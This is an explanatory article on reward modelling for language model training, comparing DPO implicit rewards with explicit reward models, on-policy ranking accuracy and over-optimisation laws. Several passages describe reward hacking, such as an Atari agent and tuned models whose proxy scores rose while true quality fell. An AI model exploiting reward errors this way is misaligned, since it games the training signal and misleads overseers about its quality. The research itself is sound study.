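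A few percentage points of accuracy can matter when a reward model labels data for further training. Lin and colleagues started with a DPO-tuned Gemma-2B that had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1%, then ran two more rounds of DPO on new answers the model generated. The win rate rose to 13.9% when an explicit reward model ranked those answers, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward was used. They ran this test on only one small model.

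### How one update changes other scores

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cause of the gap by working out how one training step changes the score of an answer outside the training pair.

An explicit reward model reads the prompt and the whole answer, which gives a hidden embedding h(x, y). Its reward is the inner product u · h(x, y), where u is a vector of learned weights. Razin and colleagues simplify by holding the hidden embeddings fixed, so that training changes only u in the explicit model and only the tokens' output vectors in the implicit one. After a step on the pair (y_w, y_l), the explicit reward of another answer y′ to a prompt x′ changes by

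learning rate × σ(−margin) × h(x′, y′) · (h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l))

where the margin is the difference between the two explicit rewards. The wording of y′ matters only through its hidden embedding. If the embeddings of "yes" and "certainly" are similar, a step that raises the reward of one also raises that of the other.

The change in the implicit reward depends on the tokens themselves. It is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in a training answer. Each term is the inner product of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient ρ. Terms for the chosen answer count positively and terms for the rejected answer negatively. For a token a in the new answer and a token b in the training answer,

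ρ = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − q(a) − p(b) + sum over v of p(v) × q(v)

where p is the model's next-token distribution at a's position and q is the distribution at b's position. These are the coefficients that the CHES score sets to one.

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.3 and "no" 0.2 in both positions, the last term is 0.38. When the chosen answer has "yes" in this position, ρ is +0.38 for a new answer that also has "yes" and −0.42 for one that has "certainly". The more similar the two contexts are, the more the update lowers the reward of "certainly". Synonyms can fill the same place in a sentence, so raising the reward of a chosen answer can lower the reward of a paraphrase of it. This failure differs from likelihood displacement because it can happen even when the chosen answer gains probability.

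If the hidden embeddings also change during training, further terms appear that depend on the network's architecture. The analysis does not predict their size.

### Why unseen tokens stay tied

In the simplest case, each answer is one token. Suppose the training pair ranks "yes" above "no", and "certainly" and "nope" are not in the data. With fixed hidden embeddings, training raises the score of "yes", lowers the score of "no" and does not change the other two. In the table, the scores of "yes" and "no" have moved by +1 and −1.

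| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (chosen) | 0.40 | 0.73 | +0.06 |
| "No" (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.14 |
| "Certainly" | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| "Nope" | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.04 |

The training pair is now in the right order, but "certainly" and "nope" have each lost a third of their probability and have the same implicit reward. Further training on this pair would lower both rewards equally, so the tie would remain.

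Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem. It assumes that:

- hidden embeddings stay fixed during training;
- every training answer is a single token;
- each type of reward model is able to rank all the training pairs correctly;
- training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and the reference model is the starting model;
- the test answers are single tokens that do not appear among the training answers.

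Under these conditions, both types reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs. On the test pairs, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 0.5 throughout training, with each tie counting as half. This holds for any prompts, hidden embeddings and initial output vectors.

The explicit model can do better, but only if the hidden embeddings are suitable. Let u\* be the shortest vector that scores the chosen answer at least 1 higher than the rejected one in every training pair. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that u\* ranks correctly.

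The theorem's conditions are narrow, since real test answers share most of their tokens with training answers. The failure also concerns new answers rather than new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite Im and Li, who proved under similar conditions that implicit rewards can generalise well to unseen prompts if the possible answers are the same as in training.

### The paraphrase test

Razin and colleagues tested whether the effect still occurs when all of a model's parameters can change, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected answers that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both types of reward model on 80 prompts, starting from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They then tested the reward models on paraphrased answers, including "My response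 would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

| Answers | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | Test | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 2% is much worse than the 50% in the theorem, because it means the implicit reward was almost always higher for the paraphrase that disagreed. The reason may be that the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text in the theorem, while the agreeing and disagreeing answers in this test have different openings. Training therefore raises the probability of "yes" in one context and lowers the probability of "no" in another.

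Suppose that after the opening of an agreeing answer, "yes" has a probability of 50% and "certainly" 10%. If training raises "yes" to 90% and shrinks the rest in proportion, "certainly" falls to 2%. Suppose also that after the opening of a disagreeing answer, "no" has a probability of 50% and "nope" 10%. If training lowers "no" to 10% and raises the rest in proportion, "nope" rises to 18%. If the paraphrases that use "certainly" and "nope" have openings with hidden embeddings similar to those of the original answers, the implicit reward falls for "certainly" and rises for "nope", which is the reverse of the preference in the labels.

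Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results. But the models trained on only eight different answers, with 50 passes through the data. A real preference dataset contains many ways of saying the same thing, and a synonym missing from one chosen answer often appears in another. The experiment shows that the mechanism operates in real networks, but its effect is probably smaller in ordinary preference training.

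### Rewording, translation and a change of subject

Razin and colleagues then used standard datasets and six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contains correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Both types of reward model ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly.

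Each test set had 200 pairs. GPT-4.1 reworded the UltraFeedback test answers with as little overlap with the originals as possible, and also translated them into French and Spanish. When the researchers checked 40 of the reworded answers by hand, 39 had kept their meaning. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six models and three random seeds.

| Test pairs | Chat training, explicit | Chat training, implicit | Maths training, explicit | Maths training, implicit |
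|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| *RewardBench*, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| *RewardBench*, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

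After chat training, the explicit reward models were more accurate than the implicit ones on all four versions of UltraFeedback. They already led by 11 points on the original test answers. Rewording lowered the accuracy of both types by about 7 points, while translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points for the explicit models and only about 3 for the implicit ones. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes in wording, but these falls in accuracy do not show that.

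Razin and colleagues explain that lead by saying that even ordinary test answers express familiar kinds of content in new words. They may be right, but the amount of training data probably matters too, because a larger dataset leaves fewer wordings unseen. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, about 50 times as many, and found gaps of less than 3 points on held-out pairs.

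The maths-trained models provide stronger evidence. Explicit models and implicit rewards both ranked 97% of held-out RewardMATH pairs correctly. On the mathematics pairs from *RewardBench*, the explicit models reached 98.8%, while the implicit rewards fell to 51.5%, about the level of guessing. The two sets of pairs differ only in the source and form of their solutions.

When the test subject differed from the training subject, the implicit rewards often did better than the explicit models. After chat training, they scored 22 points higher on the *RewardBench* mathematics pairs and 8 points higher on code. After maths training, they scored 14 points higher on code. Their whole advantage came from these two test sets. The two types tied on RewardMATH after chat training, and both scored below 50% on the four chat tests after maths training, with the explicit models slightly ahead.

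Nobody has yet explained why the implicit rewards succeed on these tests, and Razin and colleagues leave the question to future work. Oddly, implicit rewards trained on general chat ranked the *RewardBench* mathematics pairs better than those trained on mathematics, at 73.7% against 51.5%. This suggests that they were responding to some feature of the text other than whether the mathematics was correct.

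Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers. The explicit models had wider gaps on average in every test category, relative to the overall spread of their scores. Earlier theoretical work had found that wide gaps make later reinforcement learning easier.

### Must a good judge also be a good writer?

Before this work, some researchers had suggested a different cause. An implicit reward comes from a model that also writes answers, while an explicit reward model needs only to judge them. In many tasks, recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one. A model that had to learn to produce correct answers before it could recognise them would therefore rank answers less accurately.

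Razin and colleagues prove that a model can rank answers correctly without being able to write correct ones. If we multiply the reference model's probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β) and rescale so that all the probabilities add up to one, every correct answer has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect. But the total probability of a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β), which is about 22,000 when δ is 1 and β is 0.1. If the reference model solved a problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, the resulting model would still need about 5 × 10¹⁵ attempts.

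The proof shows only that such a model exists. To test whether training can produce one, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It is easy to check whether a route is valid but generally hard to find a valid one. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route, and tested it on 200 more.

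The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, and the explicit model ranked 98.0% correctly. But the model behind the implicit reward produced no valid routes when asked to write one for each network. This counts strongly against the idea that poor writing causes poor ranking. It is also consistent with the token-based explanation, because valid and invalid routes are orderings of the same ten numbers, and the test contains no unfamiliar words.

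The difficulty of writing correct answers may still explain why DPO-tuned models sometimes write worse answers than RLHF-trained models. Razin and colleagues accept this possibility and reject the explanation only for ranking accuracy.

Two further explanations for the gap between explicit and implicit reward models under rewording were tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first was that an implicit reward uses the hidden embeddings at every position in an answer, whereas an explicit one normally uses only the last, which reflects the whole text. However, an explicit model that averaged the embeddings of all positions kept its advantage. The second was that the implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, but training without a reference model did not close the gap.

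A third type of reward model uses the probability that a language model replies "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. After chat training, this type ranked 66.7% of the reworded UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 57.9% for the implicit reward. After maths training, it scored 91.8% on the *RewardBench* mathematics pairs, compared with 51.5% for the implicit reward. It also relies on a token's probability, but that token is "Yes" for every answer. The implicit reward's weakness therefore seems to come from scoring an answer by the probability of its own words.

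### Benchmarks of released models

*RM-Bench* also compared the two types after training on the same preference data, and the DPO models scored higher. Explicit models trained on four datasets scored between 52.2% and 60.1%, each lower than its DPO counterpart. *RM-Bench* attributes the difference to the DPO models' use of a reference model. Another possible reason is that the benchmark includes mathematics and code as well as chat, and implicit rewards did well on some tests of those subjects in experiments by Razin and colleagues.

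Newer benchmarks cover many more models but do not control for training data. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 sets of four answers in different styles. Each answer has a prompt for which it is the best of the four. In a set about armed robbery, for example, a short, formal definition suits someone preparing legal documents, and a long, casual explanation suits a workshop for teenagers.

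| Model | Type | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |

A reward model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four answers in the same order would score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on choosing the best. The two DPO models did only slightly better, so their implicit rewards hardly responded to the style requested in the prompt.

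The 7-point difference between the two Tulu models is more informative than the 15-point difference between the DPO model and the Skywork model, because the Tulu models share a backbone. Differences in training data could still account for part of either gap. RM-Mistral-7B is an explicit model and did no better than guessing, so the type of reward model cannot be the only factor. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and Zhou and Li acknowledge that the rankings might change with human-written text.

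Explicit models are also sensitive to rewording. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much various changes to the text of chat pairs from *RM-Bench* reduced each model's confidence in the chosen answer. Replacing words with synonyms caused a statistically significant drop in confidence in 17 of the 21 explicit models, and translation did so in 18.

Of the two DPO models in that test, Tulu-2-DPO-13B showed no significant loss under any of the ten changes. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct lost more confidence than any of the other 25 models when the answers became longer or gained Markdown formatting, measured relative to how much the loss varied between pairs. A model with a stable score can still be inaccurate, since it may rank the pairs badly both before and after the wording changes.

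## What happens to ranking accuracy on the answers a drifting model writes?

As a model trains, its answers change, so a reward model's accuracy in ranking them can fall even though the reward model stays the same. Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of familiar pairs correctly but only 55% of pairs of a new kind. If 10% of the pairs the tuned model writes are of the new kind, overall accuracy is 86.5%. If that share grows to 80%, accuracy drops to 62%.

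Training pushes the tuned model towards new kinds of answers that the reward model scores highly, and some of these score highly only because the reward model overrates them. When the reward model compares an overrated answer with a better one, it tends to get the order wrong, so its accuracy on such pairs can be well below 50%.

Researchers knew this problem from reinforcement learning in games. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) includes an experiment in which an agent learned an Atari game from a frozen reward model. The reward model's scores kept rising while the true game score fell sharply. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that such failures are hard to detect without labels on the kinds of answers the model is currently exploring. Paying people to label new answers at every stage is too expensive,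 so experiments usually rely on a gold reward, a scoring rule or strong reward model whose scores are defined as correct.

### A frozen reward model on fresh answers

Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, tracked on-policy accuracy during training on four small tasks with a known gold reward.

| Task | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| Word Collector | How many of 30 common words a 50-word answer contains |
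| Unique Nouns | Number of different nouns in a 50-token answer |
| Contrastive Distillation | Log-probability under a larger model minus that under a smaller one |
| Maths Expressions | Minus the number of edits needed to correct the working |

An explicit reward model was trained on 50,000 labelled pairs and then frozen. The model being tuned, which had 125 million parameters (1.3 billion for the maths task), wrote two answers to each prompt, the reward model chose the better one, and a DPO update followed. On most tasks, the reward model agreed with the gold reward less often on these new pairs as training went on, especially in Word Collector and Maths Expressions. At some points agreement was about 50%, which is chance level.

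The model's answers had changed a lot by then. One published sample for Unique Nouns, a reply to a request for a time-tracking app, begins "Data Strips Construction Instrumentation Store Video Police Team Tools" and received a gold reward of 40. The labelled pairs for this task came from UltraFeedback, which probably contains little text like this.

Even so, the frozen reward model was useful. The table compares final gold rewards for three methods that started from the same 50,000 pairs. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

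| Training | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Maths Expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO on the labelled pairs | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with the frozen reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| DPO on fresh answers, ranked by the frozen reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

DPO on fresh answers performed best on all four tasks, even though the reward model ranking those answers was becoming less accurate. Most of the benefit presumably came early, while the reward model could still rank them.

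### The effect of new labels

The paper's method, D2PO, starts with a reward model trained on 1,600 pairs and keeps updating it. At intervals, the gold reward labels a few pairs of the tuned model's latest answers, and the reward model trains on them. The reward model then labels many more fresh pairs for DPO. In Word Collector, for example, there were two new gold labels for every 32 pairs.

Singhal and colleagues compared three rankers on the tuned model's current answers in these runs: the updated reward model, its frozen starting version and the tuned model's own implicit DPO reward. The updated reward model stayed better than chance and sometimes improved, while the other two were often less accurate. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the implicit reward, because the tuned model learned mainly from the reward model's labels and so was unlikely to rank answers more accurately than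 the reward model did.

Singhal and colleagues also tested how quickly each type of ranker adapts. They trained the rankers on 5 or 50 newly labelled pairs of answers from the first sixteenth of the D2PO runs, then tested them on 250 other pairs from the same period. The figures are averages over five random training sets.

| Ranker | New labels | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Unique Nouns |
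|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 0 | 60% | 43% | 48% |
| Explicit reward model | 5 | 61% | 57% | 56.5% |
| Explicit reward model | 50 | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| DPO implicit reward | 0 | 56% | 44% | 54% |
| DPO implicit reward | 50 | 56.5% | 44% | 54% |

Five labels raised the explicit reward model's accuracy from below chance to above it on two tasks, while 50 hardly changed the implicit reward's accuracy. With 250 test pairs, the standard error is about 3 points, and Singhal and colleagues call the evidence initial. It is also somewhat at odds with their full runs, in which a separate DPO model trained only on gold labels labelled data about as well as the explicit reward model. Using the tuned model to rank its own answers was riskier. Training failed to converge on Unique Nouns and Maths Expressions and went badly on Word Collector, though self-ranking was the best option on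 Contrastive Distillation. The failures probably occurred because the model's labelling errors fed back into its training.

With the same total of 2,600 to 5,600 gold labels, methods that spread them over training did much better than those that used them all at the start. Compared with a simpler online method that trained only on the gold-labelled pairs, D2PO earned higher rewards on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation and reached the top reward sooner on Unique Nouns, but had no clear advantage in maths. Repeating old labels worked much less well than collecting new ones. On Word Collector, the simpler method earned a reward of 16.2 with four updates on each batch of gold labels, 12.3 with eight and 2.1 with sixteen.

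In a realistic chat setting, Llama-2-7B was the tuned model and Eurus, a strong public reward model, served as the gold reward. Updating D2PO's own reward model improved its accuracy early in training, but by less than on the small tasks. D2PO achieved higher gold rewards than the methods it was compared with for the same number of labels, but win rates on AlpacaEval 2 followed no consistent pattern.

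### Were the answers simply harder to rank?

The frozen model's accuracy may also have fallen because a model's answers to a prompt can grow more alike during training, leaving smaller differences in quality to detect. A reward model whose errors stay the same size would then rank more pairs incorrectly.

We can work out how large this effect might be. Suppose that the true differences in quality between two answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that the reward model's errors in estimating them are independent and normal with standard deviation e. Then

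accuracy = ½ + arctan(s / e) / π

If s is three times e, accuracy is 90%. If the answers become so similar that s is half of e, accuracy falls to 65%, even though the reward model is as precise as before.

Singhal and colleagues left out ties but did not otherwise control for how close the two answers' gold rewards were. They do not report this gap at each stage, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in accuracy towards 50% came from closer pairs. The updated and frozen models ranked answers from the same runs, so similarity between answers cannot explain why the updated model did better. The 1,000 to 4,000 extra labels it had seen might explain the difference, but the gains from just five fresh labels suggest that recency mattered too.

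Other evidence suggests that pairs from a single model are hard to rank. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote before any preference training. A larger reward model labelled all the pairs.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on the Pythia model's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
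|---|---|---|
| All from UltraFeedback | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Half from each | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All from the Pythia model | 66.0% | 63.0% |

The reward model trained on UltraFeedback was 17.5 points less accurate on the Pythia model's answers than on UltraFeedback's. Training on the Pythia model's answers recovered only 7.3 of those points. The training and test answers then came from the same source, so the other 10 or so points were probably lost because the pairs were harder to rank. Low accuracy on a model's own answers is therefore weak evidence of distribution shift when taken alone. A better test would be to score the same fresh pairs with the frozen reward model and with one retrained on an equal number of recent labels, comparing only pairs with similar gaps in gold reward.

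A less accurate reward model can sometimes train a model faster. In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, a perfectly accurate reward model that gave likely answers almost identical scores improved the tuned model more slowly than several inaccurate ones. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from differences in reward between answers, so they learn slowly when those differences are tiny. Across their reward models, the spread of scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts, compared with −0.28 for on-policy accuracy. The second figure is lower because the set deliberately included the perfectly accurate model with a narrow spread. Reward models that did well on UltraFeedback but poorly on the model's own answers still tended to give poor training results. Accuracy on fixed pairs can be just as misleading for the tuned model itself.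 In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), models trained offline ranked 60% to 70% of such pairs correctly and models trained online less than 50%, yet the online models wrote better answers.

### When the best fit for old answers is wrong for new ones

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited labels on the reference model's answers, collected before training begins, may not prevent the decline. Their reason is that a reward model is usually too simple to represent human preferences exactly, a problem statisticians call misspecification.

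For example, suppose that summaries improve with length up to 200 words and get worse beyond that, and that a reward model can only fit a straight line to the relationship between length and quality. If the reference model writes summaries of 50 to 150 words, the best line slopes upwards. It ranks those summaries correctly, but it also rewards length, so the tuned model learns to write longer ones. Once both summaries in a pair exceed 200 words, the same line ranks them in the wrong order. More labels on short summaries would not correct this, because the best line for those summaries would still slope upwards.

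More formally, let θ₀ be the reward model parameters with the lowest average loss on pairs from the reference model, and θ₁ those with the lowest average loss on pairs from the current tuned model. By definition,

loss of θ₀ on current pairs ≥ loss of θ₁ on current pairs

The two sides are generally equal only at the first training step, when the tuned and reference models are the same. After that, standard RLHF keeps using an estimate of θ₀ when it needs θ₁.

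The argument depends on the reward model being misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true preferences exactly. A model that could represent them would, with unlimited labels, fit both sets of answers at once. Its errors on new answers would then come from having too few examples of them, which more labels would fix. Misspecification and too few examples probably both contribute to the errors in practice, and the accuracy curves in *D2PO* cannot separate their effects.

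### Reweighting the old labels

The old labels can sometimes stand in for new ones. To estimate the average loss on the tuned model's answers from pairs that the reference model wrote, Ackermann and colleagues multiply the loss on each pair by an importance weight:

w = (π(y_w | x) × π(y_l | x)) / (π_ref(y_w | x) × π_ref(y_l | x))

A pair of answers gets more weight if the tuned model is more likely to write it than the reference model was. Which answer people prefer doesn't depend on which model wrote the pair, so the probability of the label cancels out of the weight. This weighting needs no new answers or labels.

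The trouble is noise. Return to the two kinds of answers in the first example, and suppose that new kinds make up 10% of the reference model's answers but 80% of the tuned model's. An answer of the familiar kind has a weight of 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22, and one of the new kind has a weight of 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. The weight of a pair is the product of the two. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs from the reference model, we would expect the following:

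| Answers in the pair | Number of pairs | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | 810 | 0.05 | 4% |
| One familiar, one new | 180 | 1.8 | 32% |
| Both new | 10 | 64 | 64% |

Ten pairs now have almost two-thirds of the total weight, so a few wrong labels among them could change the whole result. The effective number of examples, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is only 24. In general, the effective number for n pairs is about n / C², where C is the tuned model's coverage coefficient.

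C can be very large for whole answers. In the GPT-2 film-review test, it averaged at least 860, which would reduce the number of useful pairs by a factor of more than 700,000. Ackermann and colleagues prove a related upper limit on the reweighted model's excess loss. The limit is proportional to the largest weight, so if that weight doubles, about four times as many pairs are needed to keep the same guarantee.

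Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights to control the noise. They replace the reference model's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% reference model and 10% tuned model, which limits every weight to 10, and then raise the result to the power of 0.001. No weight can then exceed 1.003, and a pair that has become 100 nats less likely still has a weight of about 0.90. The old data therefore counts almost equally again, except for pairs that have become far less likely. Ackermann and colleagues say that this exponent roughly averages the probability ratio over tokens, but averaging over the 106 tokens of their chat answers would take an exponent of about 0.01.

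The full method alternates between retraining the reward model with these weights and running PPO. In each round, it measures the KL penalty from the latest tuned model instead of the original reference model. In the table, an 8-billion-parameter reward model acts as the gold reward and compares each model's answers with those in the dataset.

| Training | Pythia-1B, summaries | Pythia-2.8B, summaries | Pythia-6.9B, summaries | Qwen2.5-1.5B, summaries | Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat |
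|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.8% | 28.1% | 27.5% | 31.6% | 39.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 64.8% | 70.3% | 76.1% | 67.6% |
| PPO (GRPO for Pythia-6.9B) | 62.9% | 47.3% | 64.9% | 80.5% | 66.1% |
| Reweighted, two rounds | 71.4% | 63.4% | 78.6% | 87.7% | 68.5% |
| Reweighted, three rounds | 73.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 89.6% | 69.5% |

Three rounds beat ordinary reinforcement learning in every column, though only the Pythia-1B figures are averages over several runs. With GPT-4.1 nano as the labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% under PPO to 70.4%. The extra reward modelling increased computing time by about a fifth, and the chat answers became slightly less varied.

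But the weights probably account for little of the improvement. In a separate run on Pythia-1B, PPO reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7% after three rounds. Moving the starting point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. Strengthening the weights by raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 produced no trend in win rates, which stayed between 70% and 74%. Some of the remaining gain might come from retraining the reward model itself. A second reward model makes somewhat different mistakes, so answers that exploit the first model's mistakes may no longer score well. Retraining with equal weights would test this explanation, but the published comparisons do not include it.

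Ackermann and colleagues measured on-policy ranking accuracy only in a toy problem, where each "answer" was a point on a plane and the reward model was a network with four hidden units, too small to fit the bumpy true reward. The first reward model's accuracy fell quickly as the tuned model's answers shifted. Retraining with unflattened weights restored accuracy near the current answers, and the tuned model came close to the best solution in three rounds. Reweighting therefore works as the theory predicts when the reward model is too simple and the old data still covers the new answers. For language models, they showed that final win rates improved, but not that ranking did. The method also requires the probability of every training answer under the model that wrote it, so it doesn't suit public datasets drawn from many unknown sources.

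### Adapting to new answers without labels

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) retrains the reward model on the tuned model's own answers instead of reweighting old ones. In one version, the tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, and a program groups those with the same meaning. An answer from the largest group becomes the chosen answer, and one from another group the rejected answer. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented this version, it reached 57.1% on Pythia-1B summaries, compared with 62.9% for PPO, although its results varied widely between runs. Because the largest group contains what the model usually writes, the method can reward a mistake the model makes consistently.

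Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model called DIAL on old labelled pairs and new unlabelled answers. One output learns preferences from the labelled pairs, while a second, called a critic, learns to distinguish old answers from new ones. Training also adjusts the hidden embeddings until the critic can no longer separate the two groups. This is intended to make the ranking learnt on old answers carry over to new ones.

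The supporting theorem says that

error on new answers ≤ error on old answers + (K / 2) × distance between the two distributions

where K limits how fast the reward can change from one answer to a similar one. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when the two have nothing in common.

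Wu and Choudhury applied DIAL during PPO on prompts that sound dangerous, only some of which a model should refuse. After each round, they sampled new answers and adapted the reward model to them without labels. The tuned model made the right choice more often and improved faster than a model tuned with a frozen reward model. It also did better on held-out prompts.

They did not report whether the adapted reward model ranked fresh pairs more accurately. They also warn that it could mismatch the two groups, for example by giving good new answers the same embeddings as bad old ones. If training succeeds and the tuned model now writes mostly good answers, forcing them to look like the old mixture of good and bad ones may also hide the improvement.

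### A judge whose accuracy held up

Frozen rankers do not always deteriorate. For *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. The reward was a frozen judge's estimated probability that the final answer was correct. The judge, a model of about 26 billion parameters from their company FuturixAI, never saw the reference answers. They calibrated its probabilities on 1,024 answers from four other models, so that about 80% of answers it rated 0.8, for example, should be correct.

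Over 100 training steps, the tuned model wrote 25,600 answers, which a program checked against the correct solutions. The judge's average estimate stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true success rate. When a correct and an incorrect answer were picked at random from the whole run, the judge gave the correct one a higher probability 95.6% of the time. The tuned model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key instead gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%.

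Calibration cannot explain the good ranking, because the calibration formula raises or lowers all the probabilities without changing their order. A second judge was built on the same underlying model and read in the ordinary way from its next-token probabilities. It was at times more than twice as far from the true success rate as the first, but it still scored 94.3% on ranking.

Part of the contrast with *D2PO* comes from the measure, which pools answers to different problems, so a judge can score well just by separating hard problems from easy ones. Ranking answers to the same problem is harder. When only one of eight answers was correct, the judge put it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor also give the ranking figures for the run as a whole, which could hide a gradual decline.

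The conditions were also easier. The judge was about 15 times larger than the model it assessed, and its training did not depend on that model's earlier answers. After 100 steps, the tuned model was still writing worked solutions, though somewhat longer ones, whereas the Unique Nouns model had stopped writing sentences. The correctness of a mathematical answer also does not depend on its style, while a reward model trained on preferences may rely on features that happened to accompany good answers in the old data. Because all these differences occur together, and the study covers one subject and one run per reward, we cannot tell which matters most.

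The same judge did worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the model mostly failed. Its average estimate was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct, and the pooled ranking figure fell to 89%. This shift came more from the choice of problems than from training. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, which would correct the judge's overconfidence but not its ranking. In a separate test on programming tasks, a hundred labels reduced the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy from 14 to 9 percentage points.

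## How far can a model drift before its answers get worse?

A model has to drift from its reference model to improve, since without drift it would write the same answers as before. But beyond some point, further training raises the model's score on the training signal while its answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured how answer quality rises and then falls with drift in reinforcement learning and fitted a formula to the results, which researchers later applied to DPO.

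### A law for reinforcement learning

Measuring such a curve takes far more labels than people can supply, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then used PPO, without a KL penalty, to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters to score well on a proxy, and tracked its gold score during training.

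Let d be the square root of the reverse KL from the starting model. The gain in gold score was close to

R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The peak is where the slope is zero:

a − b log d − b = 0, so d = exp(a / b − 1)

The gain at the peak is b times the distance at the peak. The gain returns to zero at d = exp(a / b), which is e times the distance at the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL there. Past that point, the model writes worse answers than it did before training.

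Every curve of this form has the same shape if we divide distance by the distance at which the gain peaks. At a fraction x of that peak distance, the gain is x × (1 − log x) times the maximum.

| KL as a share of the KL at the peak | Gain as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 1% | 33% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 100% | 100% |
| 400% | 61% |
| 740% | 0% |
| 900% | −30% |

Stopping at a quarter of the ideal KL therefore loses 15% of the possible gain, while going to four times the ideal loses 39%. The first few nats also bring the largest gains. The formula exaggerates this at very small distances, where its slope becomes infinite, and Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold there.

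The constant a was about the same for all proxy sizes, but b was smaller for larger proxies. Small changes in b matter a lot because b is inside the exponential. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.40, the gold score peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 1.8. If b falls to 0.35, the peak moves to 41 nats and the gain rises to 2.2.

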